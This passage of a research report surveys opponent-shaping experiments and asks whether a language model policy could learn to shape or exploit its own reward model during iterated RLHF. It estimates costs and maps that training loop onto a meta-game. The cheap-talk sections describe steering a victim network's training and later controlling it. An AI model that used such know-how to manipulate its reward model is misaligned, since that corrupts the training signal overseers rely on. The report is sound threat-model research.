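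Lu and colleagues tested this explanation with an opponent that doesn't lag. It sees the shaper's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps before playing, which brings it close to the best response. M-FOS still earned −0.71. The two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured the shaper, a pattern characteristic of extortion. An extortioner with a multiple of three also earns −0.71 from an opponent that always cooperates. So slow learning explains only part of the shaper's advantage. An opponent that responds perfectly to each policy still loses out because it doesn't account for how refusing to cooperate might lead the shaper to offer better terms.

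In matching pennies against a naive learner, M-FOS earned 0.20 per round, winning 60% of rounds, while LOLA earned 0.02. LOLA drifts towards random play, where neither side can gain. M-FOS repeatedly draws the learner's policy towards one face of the coin, then changes its own play before the learner adapts.

M-FOS clearly lost only in the Chicken Game, against LOLA. In this game, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while each loses 100 in a crash. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored 0.97 by driving straight almost every time while the learner swerved. Against LOLA, it scored −0.94 and LOLA scored 0.87. With a learned first policy, the scores became 0.5 for M-FOS and −1.5 for LOLA. Every outcome except a crash sums to zero, so the two must have crashed in about 0.5% of those rounds. Two LOLA agents crashed in about 86% of rounds and averaged −85.96.

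### What these results depend on

The M-FOS scores above come from whichever outer-loop optimiser did better in each pairing. The prisoner's dilemma results look less uniform when the optimisers are shown separately. Each cell gives the shaper's average reward and then the opponent's, with the pair from the main table in bold. M-MAML is a comparison method that learns a good starting policy, usually close to tit-for-tat, and then updates naively.

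| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | **−0.51, −2.14** | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | **−0.73, −2.09** |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | **−0.67, −1.86** |

No single version of M-FOS produced both of the paper's best-known results. The version trained with PPO did not beat LOLA, and the naive learner's score stayed above −2 against the version trained with the genetic algorithm. The table does show that a search can find policies that exploit LOLA. But language models are usually trained with PPO or a similar policy-gradient method, so the PPO column is the better guide to what their training might discover. In that column, the shaper exploited the naive learner and M-MAML but not LOLA.

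The matrix games also made shaping easier than it would be in practice, because M-FOS had access to the opponent's policy and Lu and colleagues used exact returns. M-FOS did not beat LOLA by having more information, since LOLA also had exact returns, plus a perfect model of how the learner would update. However, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each kind of opponent before testing it on that kind, while LOLA began each match without any training.

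Later experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest how much M-FOS gains from seeing the opponent's policy. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. M-FOS earned 3.88 per round against a naive learner. A variant that saw only the moves of the last episode earned 3.13, losing most of the gain over mutual cooperation. In matching pennies, the drop was smaller, from 0.47 to 0.40. Lee and colleagues built this variant themselves and had no published result to check it against.

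The original results replicate. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS twice on Lu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma and got about −0.48 for the shaper and −2.17 for the learner. In matching pennies, they got only 0.13 with the learning rate printed in the paper, but 0.19 with the ten times higher rate in the published code.

### Longer and larger games

Khan and colleagues moved to sampled play, with opponents that learn by PPO. In the prisoner's dilemma, their Shaper agent reached −0.1 per round and its opponent −2.8, so Shaper defected while the opponent cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten. M-FOS reached −0.6 against −2.3, and the Good Shepherd method, which uses one fixed policy, reached −1.0 against −1.3. These are rewards after convergence, so they can't be compared directly with Lu and colleagues' averages over a trial. In matching pennies, Shaper earned 0.9 per round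 and M-FOS 0.8. These results show that an agent can shape a naive learner without exact returns and without seeing the learner's policy.

The results were quite different in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma. Shaper's opponent earned 21.5 per episode, nearly as much as Shaper's own 22.4 and almost four times what naive learners earn with each other. Learners facing M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned about 24, more than the shapers themselves, which earned 15.5 and 16.2 respectively.

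Shaper also reached cooperation differently, by controlling which behaviour the learner could try as well as how much reward that behaviour earned. During the first 20 episodes, it picked up almost every coin, especially the "defect" coins, and left mostly "cooperate" coins for the learner. When the two met, the learner therefore held mostly cooperate coins, received some reward and learned to collect that mix again. By the end, cooperate coins made up about 60% of the learner's holdings and 40% of Shaper's, compared with about 10% for two naive learners. This game is closer than the matrix games to the situation of a language model and its reward model, because the reward model learns from the language model's outputs.

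Shapers that had trained only on naive learners did not always do well against each other. In the same game, two Shaper agents earned about 16.5 each, and two M-FOS agents did about as well. But a Shaper agent and an M-FOS agent earned only 7.3 and 5.1 when they played each other, and two Good Shepherd agents earned nothing.

### The flaw in the Coin Game

The Coin Game was the usual test of whether shaping works beyond matrix games. Each player earns 1 for any coin it picks up and loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. In Lu and colleagues' version, M-FOS earned 44.26 over a trial against a naive PPO learner, which earned −24.62. Over the trial, that learner picked up a growing share of its own coins. Two naive learners playing each other earned 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents earned 20.56 each.

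Khan and colleagues found two problems with the Coin Game. The first became clear when the Good Shepherd, which has no memory in this game, scored higher than Shaper, whose memory spans the trial. The Good Shepherd scored 5.44 per episode to its opponent's −4.17, while Shaper scored 4.63 to −3.35. The board often reveals the last move, so a policy without memory can still punish a defection. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, since the pieces start that way only about 0.1% of the time. A high score therefore doesn't show that a shaper remembers what its opponent did, let alone that it tracks how the opponent is learning.

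The other problem is that a trained agent can collect the coins before a new learner reaches them, leaving the new learner too little reward to learn anything. Its low score then looks like successful exploitation. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that a new learner can still learn against a trained naive one. In the original game it struggled, but when each player saw the board centred on itself, the new learner eventually collected about as many coins as its opponent. Under these conditions a trained naive learner earned only 0.70 per episode against a new one, so skill at collecting coins doesn't explain scores of 4 or 5.

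Lu and colleagues' Coin Game results predate this check. Starvation may account for part of the learner's score of −24.62, but it wouldn't explain why the learner came to prefer its own coins. Lee and colleagues reran the published code and got a more extreme result, 70.89 for M-FOS and −75.00 for the learner. Picking up one's own coin adds 1 to the players' combined score, and taking the other player's coin subtracts 1. The combined score was about 20 in the original experiment and −4 in the rerun, so in the rerun the players took slightly more of each other's coins than of their own. The rerun therefore shows exploitation with little of the cooperation found in the original experiment.

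### More than two players

Souly and colleagues placed a single Shaper agent among naive learners in groups of three to five. The groups played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In Snowdrift, one player can clear the road for everyone. In the tragedy of the commons and the stag hunt, cooperation pays only if enough players take part.

In most of these games, groups with a Shaper agent had higher total welfare than groups with a LOLA agent. With three players, Shaper exploited the learners in every game. With four or five players, its success varied, and the improvement over purely naive groups shrank. Shaper had the most trouble in games where a majority had to cooperate before anyone was rewarded. Group size was not the only factor. The four-player and five-player versions of the tragedy of the commons both need three cooperators. Players who choose at random meet that threshold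 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% in a group of five, so the larger group finds the good outcome more easily.

One plausible reason for the decline is that a shaper makes only one move per round for the whole group, though Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. The shaper can't reward a learner that just cooperated without also rewarding those that defected, so each learner gets a weaker signal about its own behaviour.

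The effect of adding more shapers also depended on the game. In Snowdrift, adding shapers raised welfare because they could more easily leave the shovelling to a naive learner. In three-player versions of the tragedy of the commons and the stag hunt, two shapers coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting. Shapers failed to coordinate in larger groups.

### The DUOS tournament

Most results so far come from shapers that met the kind of opponent they trained on. Lee and colleagues ran tournaments in five games among nine methods, including their own, DUOS. Only four methods played all five games. In the matrix games, each pairing lasted 50 episodes, and agents that learn during play updated after each episode. The table scales scores within each game so that the best entrant gets 1 and the worst gets 0, counting entrants not shown.

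| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Shaper | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUOS came first overall, though in the individual games it ranked first, second, third, fifth and third. In the prisoner's dilemma it won with an average of 2.18 per round, despite earning less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. The score counts an agent's own reward and ignores the margin. Against the naive learner, DUOS (3.96) was only slightly ahead of M-FOS (3.88). It gained more from opponents that shape. With a version of LOLA that estimates the other player's policy from its moves, DUOS earned 2.58 and LOLA 2.76, close to mutual cooperation. M-FOS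 and Shaper earned 1.42 and 1.35 when they met, close to mutual defection. Both had trained only against naive learners, so neither had any practice with an opponent that pushes back. (Shaper may be better than its result in this game suggests, since Lee and colleagues' copy narrowly failed their reproduction check.)

The same weakness lowers rewards most in Chicken. Shaper and M-FOS had learned to drive straight and wait for the other player to give way. DUOS didn't give way either, so when it played them, both sides crashed in most rounds and earned almost nothing. The naive learner, which swerves, finished second out of seven. DUOS had learned its rule in the prisoner's dilemma and had no training on Chicken. A version trained on Chicken gave way to M-FOS and earned 0.98 per round instead of 0.11, but it was much easier to exploit.

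The rankings depend on which methods take part. DUOS was first in the Chicken tournament with 1.81 per round, but fell to third with 1.52 after Lee and colleagues added Shaper.

### Does the opponent learn because the shaper changes?

Replaying DUOS's prisoner's dilemma trials with its final policy fixed from the start tests shaping more directly than a high score does. In the original trials, DUOS and the naive learner each cooperated in about half the rounds at first. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. In the replay, the learner ended up cooperating in 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS's reward in the last episode was 1.37, compared with 4.39 in the original trials. The final policy exploits cooperation that earlier policies had produced in the learner, and it couldn't have produced that cooperation on its own.

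The replay rules out DUOS's final policy as the cause, so the sequence of policies mattered here. Other fixed policies, such as tit-for-tat and extortion, do teach naive learners to cooperate. The tournament's naive learner also took larger steps than any learner DUOS had trained against, so the rule's success didn't depend on one learning rate.

Training against exploiters helped mainly in matching pennies. Lee and colleagues measured exploitability by training a new opponent to earn as much as possible against the finished rule, then subtracting what a standard strategy earns against it. This opponent could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. In matching pennies, exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144 and improved in all ten runs. DUOS beat three of its six tournament opponents before training against exploiters and all six afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability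 fell from 0.106 to 0.078 but improved in only three of five runs, which is too uncertain to count as a gain.

DUOS had not learned to shape in the Coin Game, and it lost to M-FOS and Shaper there. Yet it earned 0.230 per step against the naive PPO learner, which earned −0.216. An agent can therefore beat a naive learner by a wide margin just by learning better, so a lopsided score does not establish shaping. The replay with a frozen policy, or Khan and colleagues' comparison with a trained naive learner, distinguishes shaping from better learning.

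### Language models as shapers and opponents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies opponent shaping to two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. Its method, ShapeLLM, replaces Shaper's recurrent memory with text. The shaper's prompt gives the payoffs, the last round's moves and a count of each outcome so far in the trial. Each model answers with a single token, such as C or D. The opponent updates by PPO after each 20-round episode, and the shaper updates after each five-episode trial.

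In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Two ordinary learners ended at 1 each. A shaper scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, which is nearly complete exploitation. The shaper also won almost every round of matching pennies, scoring 0.99, and secured its preferred outcome in Chicken, with 2.98 to the opponent's 1.01. These results held against opponents with different initial tendencies to cooperate, although a separate shaper was trained for each one. When the prompt gave the payoffs as a table, the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50.

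ShapeLLM reached cooperative outcomes in two other games. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together gives each player 4, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Two ordinary learners settled on hunting hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, each player earned 3.96. The second game was a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 instead of 3 and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The shaper earned 5.88 and the opponent 2.86. Ordinary learners still ended in mutual defection with these payoffs, so the larger reward was not enough on its own. The result shows that a shaper with a stake in cooperation can get its opponent to cooperate, but not that self-interested shaping leads to cooperation in general.

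How far these results count as shaping depends on what happens to the opponent between trials. In M-FOS, Shaper and DUOS, each trial starts with a new opponent, so the shaper has to learn something that works on learners it hasn't played before. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes initialising both models at the beginning of training and mentions no reset after that. The opponent therefore seems to have carried its learned weights from one trial to the next, while the shaper's weights were also changing. The evaluation is consistent with this, since it consists of 100 games between the two models that had trained together.

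If so, the experiments show that one language model came to exploit another during a shared training run, but not that the finished shaper could do the same to a fresh opponent. They also don't isolate the cause. In one control, an ordinary learner received the running count of outcomes within each episode and still ended in mutual defection, so the extra information doesn't explain the result. But the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma also had a learning rate one tenth of its opponent's and updated a fifth as often, while the two ordinary learners in the baseline had equal learning speeds. Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations of naive learners showed that learning speeds alone can change the outcome.

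The opponent scored only 0.10, although it could have scored at least 1 by always defecting. It may have stopped exploring. A model that almost always answers C produces hardly any examples of defection, so it has little chance to learn that defecting scores higher. The same paper reports something similar with a reordered prompt. Both models began with nearly deterministic policies, and in some runs they never changed them until the training objective included a bonus for varied answers.

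The experiment is still relevant to reward models despite the missing reset, because a policy in iterated RLHF also trains alongside a single history of reward models, without thousands of fresh ones to practise on. But without the reset, it is unclear whether ShapeLLM's shaper learned to teach or just adapted slowly to one particular opponent and scored well against it. Freezing the trained shaper and letting an untrained copy of gemma-2-2b-it learn against it would distinguish the two.

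## How much of a learner's training has been shaped, and at what cost?

Most shaping experiments cover between 5 and 600 of the opponent's updates. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) trained a shaper to influence another network's entire training run, from random initialization through up to 1,024 updates. The table gives each method's number of opponent updates per trial.

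| Method | Opponent updates in one trial |
|---|---|
| ShapeLLM | 5 |
| Meta-MAPG | 7 |
| Good Shepherd | 50 |
| M-FOS | 16 in the Coin Game, 100 in matrix games |
| COALA-PG | 20 in the prisoner's dilemma, 100 in the river-cleaning game |
| DUOS | 100 in training, 50 in tournaments |
| Shaper | 100 in the prisoner's dilemma, 500 in grid-world matrix games, 600 in the Coin Game |
| Adversarial Cheap Talk | 32 in Cartpole, 128 in Pendulum, 256 in Reacher, 1,024 in Breakout |

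The amount of learning in one update varies. In the matrix games, M-FOS's opponent takes one gradient step after each episode. In the Coin Game, the opponent uses PPO and passes over each episode's data 80 times, according to the settings Lee and colleagues list, so 16 updates there involve more optimisation than 100 in the prisoner's dilemma. (The COALA-PG figure for the prisoner's dilemma also comes from Lee and colleagues' reconstruction.) The Breakout learner passes over its data 32 times per update, or nearly 33,000 times per run. If each retraining of the reward model counts as one update, iterated RLHF is short by comparison, with four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

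A shaper can keep its influence for longer than the trials it trained on. Khan and colleagues had new learners keep training against already-trained shapers until their rewards stopped changing, which took 1,000 episodes in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma and 5,000 in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, the learner's reward fell further, from −3.35 to −4.84, so the extra training didn't help it escape the shaper's influence. In the grid-world game, the learner had little to escape from because both players were already doing well. Its reward rose from 21.5 to 22.4 per episode, while Shaper's fell from 22.4 to 21.9.

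### Shaping a complete training run

Cheap talk is an economist's term for messages that cost nothing to send and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, such messages are the shaper's only means of influence. At each step the learner, which they call the victim, observes the true state $s$ of its environment with a few extra numbers attached. The shaper is a function $f_\phi$ that computes these numbers from the state. The victim then chooses its action from both:

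$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, f_\phi(s))$$

The messages don't hide any of the victim's observations, and they don't affect the rewards or the next state. The shaper doesn't observe the victim's actions or parameters. Its function is deterministic and stays the same throughout the victim's training, so it can't add noise or react to the victim's progress. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to know when training began or how far it had got. Lu and colleagues compare the messages to tags on content that later trains a recommender system, and to billboards in the background of driving footage.

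Lu and colleagues trained the shaper with evolution strategies. For each candidate function, they randomly initialized a victim and trained it to the end with PPO, attaching the candidate's messages to every observation. The candidate's score was the victim's average reward over the whole run, or the negative of that average if the aim was harm. As in the Good Shepherd method, the shaper keeps one fixed policy for the whole trial.

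The victims were small networks learning to balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swing up a pendulum, move a robot arm to a target (Reacher) or play a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. The shaper's message was a set of extra numbers appended to those describing the state, two after the original four in Cartpole and 32 after the original 400 in Breakout. Lu and colleagues tested each finished shaper on new victims, ten in each of the three control tasks. For comparison, they trained other victims with messages that were always zero or came from a random, untrained function.

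Victims that received harmful messages earned far less reward during training than either comparison group. To find out why, Lu and colleagues split Cartpole episodes into ten segments by time and computed the gradient each segment would contribute to the victim's update. With harmful messages, the gradients from early and late segments conflicted, so improving at the start of an episode made the victim worse at the end. This is catastrophic interference, in which a network loses one skill while learning another.

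Helpful messages had the opposite effect. The gradients from different segments reinforced each other, and victims learned faster. In Cartpole, these messages helped even more than the outputs of an already trained policy, which is surprising because those outputs practically tell the victim what to do. The shaper had apparently found inputs that suited the way the victim learns, and such inputs need not contain the answer.

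In a second set of experiments, the shaper tried to control the victim after training. One function sent messages while the victim learned its normal task, and another sent them once the victim's parameters were frozen. Evolution strategies improved the two functions together. The second function also received a randomly chosen goal of its own: a position for the cart, an angle for the pendulum or a point for the arm to reach. It could not access the victim's parameters or practise on that particular victim.

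The two functions together steered victims almost as well as a PPO agent that controlled the cart, pendulum or arm directly. To measure how much the training messages contributed, Lu and colleagues trained some victims with random messages, then trained a PPO agent to steer each frozen victim by sending it messages. In Reacher, this agent couldn't gain full control, so the learned training messages must have made victims easier to steer. In Pendulum, victims trained with the learned messages responded to later messages with a wider range of actions, and ten separately trained victims responded in nearly the same way. This consistency helps explain how the second function could control a new victim.

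Lu and colleagues also compared their harmful shaper in Cartpole with an earlier method, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL). The RARL adversary had the advantage of being able to send random messages, change its behaviour during the run and train directly against the victim's current policy. It still did less harm, because the victim eventually learned to ignore its messages. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the adversary improving its current results, as a naive learner does, without accounting for how the victim would develop.

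But the fixed function had also been improved over millions of earlier victims, while the RARL adversary had to learn during one victim's run. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a long horizon from the benefit of practice. A policy in ordinary iterated RLHF is closer to the RARL adversary in how much practice it gets.

### Why harmless messages have an effect

A victim could ignore the messages without losing any reward, so it isn't obvious why they have any effect. Lu and colleagues proved two propositions that narrow down the cause.

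The first concerns a tabular victim, which stores a separate policy entry for every combination of state and message. If its initial policy treats all messages alike, the choice of messages can't affect its performance at any point in training, because the messages only relabel the states. Suppose two copies of the victim train with different message functions, $f$ and $g$. In state $s$, one copy uses only the entry for $(s, f(s))$ and the other only the entry for $(s, g(s))$. These entries start out equal, so both copies are equally likely to take each action, receive each reward and reach each next state, and the same learning rule gives both entries the same update. By induction, the entries stay equal throughout training.

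A neural network uses the same parameters for every input, so an update for one combination of state and message also changes its behaviour in others. The messages can change how learning in one state carries over to another by making the states look more or less alike. They can't affect a tabular victim, which stores a separate entry for each combination, so their influence must come from how the network generalises.

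The second proposition concerns victims whose learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in any Markov decision process, the standard kind of environment. Such a victim still reaches an optimal policy when it receives messages, because the state and message together form another Markov decision process. The best possible return is also unchanged, since messages affect neither rewards nor transitions.

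This protection is limited. Messages can still slow the victim's learning, and PPO with a neural network isn't guaranteed to reach an optimal policy anyway. The proposition covers only the messages that the victim receives during training. A policy that is optimal for those can respond in any way to messages it has never encountered, so the sender could use new messages to control the victim after training.

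Reward models are also neural networks that have to generalise from the outputs in their training data to new ones. The closest equivalent of a cheap-talk message would be a feature of an output that doesn't affect the labeller's choice. The experiments show that features irrelevant to the task can change how a network learns, but the victims were learning from rewards, whereas a reward model learns from labelled comparisons.

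### How many trials a shaper needs

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on how much experience a shaper needs. The bound is for a simplified version of M-FOS that replaces the continuous range of policies with a grid of spacing $\lambda$. The shaper learns with R-max, an algorithm that explores everything because it assumes the highest possible reward for any combination of state and action it has tried too few times. The opponent is a naive learner that keeps a table of estimated values for its actions.

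If the meta-game has $N_S$ states and $N_A$ actions, then with high probability the shaper's policy is nearly optimal in all but

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{N_S^2 \, N_A}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}\right)$$

steps of the meta-game. Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in return, $\gamma$ is the discount factor from one step to the next, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The grid adds a further error, which shrinks as its spacing becomes finer.

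The difficulty is the size of $N_S$ and $N_A$. Let $|S||A|$ be the number of combinations of state and action in the underlying game, and $n$ the number of players. An action in the meta-game is a whole policy, so

$$N_A \le \left(\frac{2\sqrt{|S||A|}}{\lambda} + 1\right)^{|S||A|}.$$

The number of states depends on what the shaper observes:

$$N_S \le \left(\frac{2\sqrt{n|S||A|}}{\lambda} + 1\right)^{n|S||A|} \text{ for policies}, \qquad N_S = \left(|S||A|\right)^{nh} \text{ for past play}.$$

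In the second case, $h$ is the total length of play the shaper remembers. In both cases, the bound grows exponentially with the size of the underlying game and the number of players.

A longer shaping horizon affects the bound differently in the two cases. If the shaper observes policies, the horizon affects the bound only through the discount factor. Halving $1-\gamma$ roughly doubles how far ahead the shaper looks and multiplies the bound by 64. If the shaper has to remember all past play, $h$ includes every round of every episode in the trial, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of opponent updates.

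Fung and colleagues tested the second case in matching pennies, with one round per episode. In this game $|S||A| = 2$ and $n = 2$, so $N_S^2 = 16^h$, and each additional remembered step should multiply the required experience by 16. They tried memories of two, three and four steps, with three runs each, and reported growth consistent with this prediction. Even for this small game, they had to simplify the method by letting the shaper choose only between heads and tails instead of among whole policies.

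The version that observes policies couldn't run because its table didn't fit in memory. With a grid spacing of 0.1, for example, the formulas allow for 2.8 million states and about 860 actions, or 2.4 billion combinations. Halving the spacing makes the table about 60 times larger.

These are upper bounds for an algorithm that learns about every cell of the grid separately, so they don't prove that shaping needs this much experience. For repeated matching pennies with one round of memory, the bound for a shaper that observes policies exceeds $10^{96}$ steps at a spacing of 0.1. M-FOS learned to exploit a naive learner in that game with about 420 million opponent updates. It could do so because its meta-policy is a neural network, which applies what it learns about one policy to similar ones.

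### What the same number of trials would cost with reward models

Running millions of trials is feasible when the opponent is tiny. Lu and colleagues ran both the environments and the victims' training entirely on GPUs. In Cartpole, they trained 8,388,608 victims from scratch in two hours on four GPUs, or 3.4 milliseconds of GPU time per victim. Their longest experiment, on controlling the Reacher arm after training, took 20 hours on the same hardware.

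The compute needed rises quickly with the size of the game. Khan and colleagues needed about five days on eight GPUs to train one shaper in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma. They list settings of 1,000 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds of evolution, so evaluating one candidate took about 3.5 seconds of GPU time. That is a thousand times as long as training a Cartpole victim.

Suppose, for illustration, that one complete history of a reward model takes one GPU-hour, including the policy's training between rounds. The table applies this figure to the number of trials in several experiments. The numbers for Shaper, COALA-PG, DUOS and M-FOS come from Lee and colleagues' training runs or follow from their settings.

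| Shaper and game | Trials | GPU-years at one GPU-hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper, prisoner's dilemma | 10,000,000 | 1,142 |
| Adversarial Cheap Talk, Cartpole | 8,388,608 | 958 |
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | 4,194,304 | 479 |
| DUOS, prisoner's dilemma | at least 1,024,000 | 117 |
| COALA-PG, prisoner's dilemma | 384,000 | 44 |
| DUOS trained only on copies of itself, prisoner's dilemma | 256,000 | 29 |
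| Adversarial Cheap Talk, Breakout | 32,768 | 3.7 |
| M-FOS trained for self-play, Coin Game | about 900 | 0.1 |

The self-play variant of DUOS took 256,000 trials, but it learned to cooperate with its own copies and never played against a naive learner, so that figure is a poor guide to how many trials it takes to exploit one. The full version, which does exploit naive learners, needed at least four times as many trials, not counting those used to train the opponents that tried to exploit it.

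A developer with many GPUs could run these trials in parallel. With 10,000 GPUs, 958 GPU-years would take about five weeks, and 29 GPU-years about a day. But if each history took 1,000 GPU-hours, those times would rise to 96 years and almost three years.

Labels would be another expense. One history in Wolf and colleagues' experiment used about 4,000 comparisons, so 256,000 histories would need about a billion. People couldn't realistically label that many, so a language model would have to do it, as in that experiment.

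The trial counts are also not minimums. Breakout was the largest of the cheap-talk environments and had the longest runs, yet its shaper did harm after training on 1/256 as many victims as Cartpole's. Researchers seem to have run as many trials as their computing resources allowed, and trials with tiny networks take very little compute. The Cartpole figure of 958 GPU-years therefore doesn't show that a shaper would need that much compute to exploit a reward model.

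### Could shaping a reward model cost less?

One way to save compute would be to train the shaper on small stand-in reward models and then use it on a large one. If each stand-in's history took one GPU-second, 8.4 million histories would take about 97 GPU-days. This would work only if what the shaper learned also applied to the larger model.

The cheap-talk experiments give little reason to expect that. Lu and colleagues tested their shapers on victims with new random starting parameters, but with the same architecture and learning settings as the victims in training. The messages worked only through how those networks generalised, and a larger network may generalise differently. The ten Pendulum victims responded almost identically, which shows that an effect can carry over between networks of the same design, but the experiments didn't test whether it carries over to a different one.

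Shaping through rewards seems to transfer more easily. Balaguer and colleagues' shaper trained on simulated learners but also raised the welfare of human groups, and DUOS exploited a naive learner that took larger steps than any it had trained against. A shaper that rewards cooperation can influence any learner that updates towards higher reward, whatever its architecture. But a reward model is trained to predict labels, not to earn rewards from the policy. Shaping it would depend on how it generalises from its training data, so the cheap-talk results are probably the better guide.

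Rules learned in one game have worked in others, but they earned less than rules trained on those games. In tournaments without Shaper, the rule that DUOS learned in the prisoner's dilemma earned 1.81 per round in Chicken, while a version that Lee and colleagues trained on Chicken earned 2.11. In the stag hunt, the difference was 0.25 per round. But these games all have two players and two actions, and the Coin Game needed a different kind of rule.

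Better algorithms could also reduce the number of trials. COALA-PG correctly weighs the shaper's effect on a batch, and in Lee and colleagues' reconstruction it trained on about 1/65 as many opponent updates as Shaper. It also learned less, earning 2.02 per round against the tournament's naive learner, compared with Shaper's 3.53. But Lee and colleagues, like Meulemans and colleagues, trained COALA-PG on shorter trials than the tournament's, so the scores don't show which method uses experience more efficiently.

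Whether DUOS or M-FOS used fewer training trials also varied by game. When Lee and colleagues trained both for self-play in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS used 256,000 trials and M-FOS about 2.8 million. In the Coin Game, DUOS used 243,200 and M-FOS about 900, yet they earned nearly the same reward over a trial.

M-FOS may have needed so few trials there because each one contained 512 parallel games. Its policy gradient can learn from every action in those games, while evolution strategies get only one score for the whole trial. A policy likewise writes many outputs during one reward model's history and could learn something from each. At one GPU-hour per trial, 900 trials would take a single GPU about five weeks. But those trials covered only 16 opponent updates, and M-FOS's self-play results in this game have been hard to reproduce. M-FOS would also probably need more trials over a longer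 horizon, because its gradient would get noisier.

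## Can training against a reward model be written as the same kind of game?

Training against a reward model formally has the same parts as the M-FOS meta-game, which we assume when we count a reward model's history as one trial. Lu and colleagues require only that the opponent have parameters and update them by some rule after each inner episode. A reward model fits that description if developers retrain it on the policy's outputs.

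Parts of this correspondence are already in print. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, include the parameters of the reward function in the state of the environment, where both the agent's actions and the user's corrections can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, do the same with a person's changing preferences. The closest version is by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They describe iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The policy leads and the reward model follows:

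$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\theta, \phi)$$

$J$ is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, and $L$ is the reward model's prediction error on the outputs of policy $\theta$. The formula covers a reward model that responds to the policy once, training until its error is as low as possible, while M-FOS covers a series of responses, each of which may stop before that point.

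Other game framings assign the roles differently. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) tries both the policy and the reward function as leader. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), includes a method called STA-RLHF in which the policy leads. But in the survey's most common type of game, both players are policies that compete to have their outputs preferred. The source of the preferences isn't a player, so neither policy has a reward model to shape.

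No published source appears to combine these ideas with M-FOS's trials, so the mapping below is this report's own. It joins Lu and colleagues' meta-game to Wolf and colleagues' retraining loop.

| M-FOS | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|
| Opponent's parameters | Reward model's parameters, optimiser state and stored comparisons |
| Shaper's inner policy | Language model's policy in one round |
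| Opponent's update | Labelling new outputs and retraining on them |
| Return from an inner episode | Policy's average score in that round, minus the KL penalty |
| Trial | One reward model's history, from its first fit to its last retraining |
| Outer loop | Changes to the shaper after whole histories |

Let $\phi_k$ be the reward model's parameters in round $k$, $m_k$ its optimiser's state and $D_k$ its stored comparisons. One update is then

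$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \mathrm{Label}(\theta_k), \qquad (\phi_{k+1}, m_{k+1}) = \mathrm{Train}(\phi_k, m_k, D_{k+1}).$$

The stored comparisons belong in the state because the parameters alone don't determine what the reward model learns next. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, only the data carried over from one reward model to the next. If each round adds the same number of comparisons and none are discarded, the newest round's comparisons make up half the pool after two rounds and a quarter after four. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* pools data from all earlier iterations so that the reward function changes slowly. The optimiser's state, such as a running average of past gradients, matters only when retraining continues from the previous weights.

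### How a reward model differs from an opponent

Formally, a reward model is a naive learner whose payoff is $-L$, the negative of its prediction error. But the policy has no reward to offer it or withhold from it, so the policy can't shape it the way tit-for-tat shapes other naive learners. The policy can affect the reward model only by changing which outputs the labeller compares.

Looking ahead can help even against a learner that only fits labels. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to label them as real or generated. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) trained the generator against the discriminator as it would be after $K$ more updates, and differentiated through those updates. Ordinary generators tend to concentrate on whichever image the discriminator is currently most likely to label as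 real, then switch to another once the discriminator learns to label that one as generated. Looking ahead discourages this because the generator's objective includes how the discriminator will change in response.

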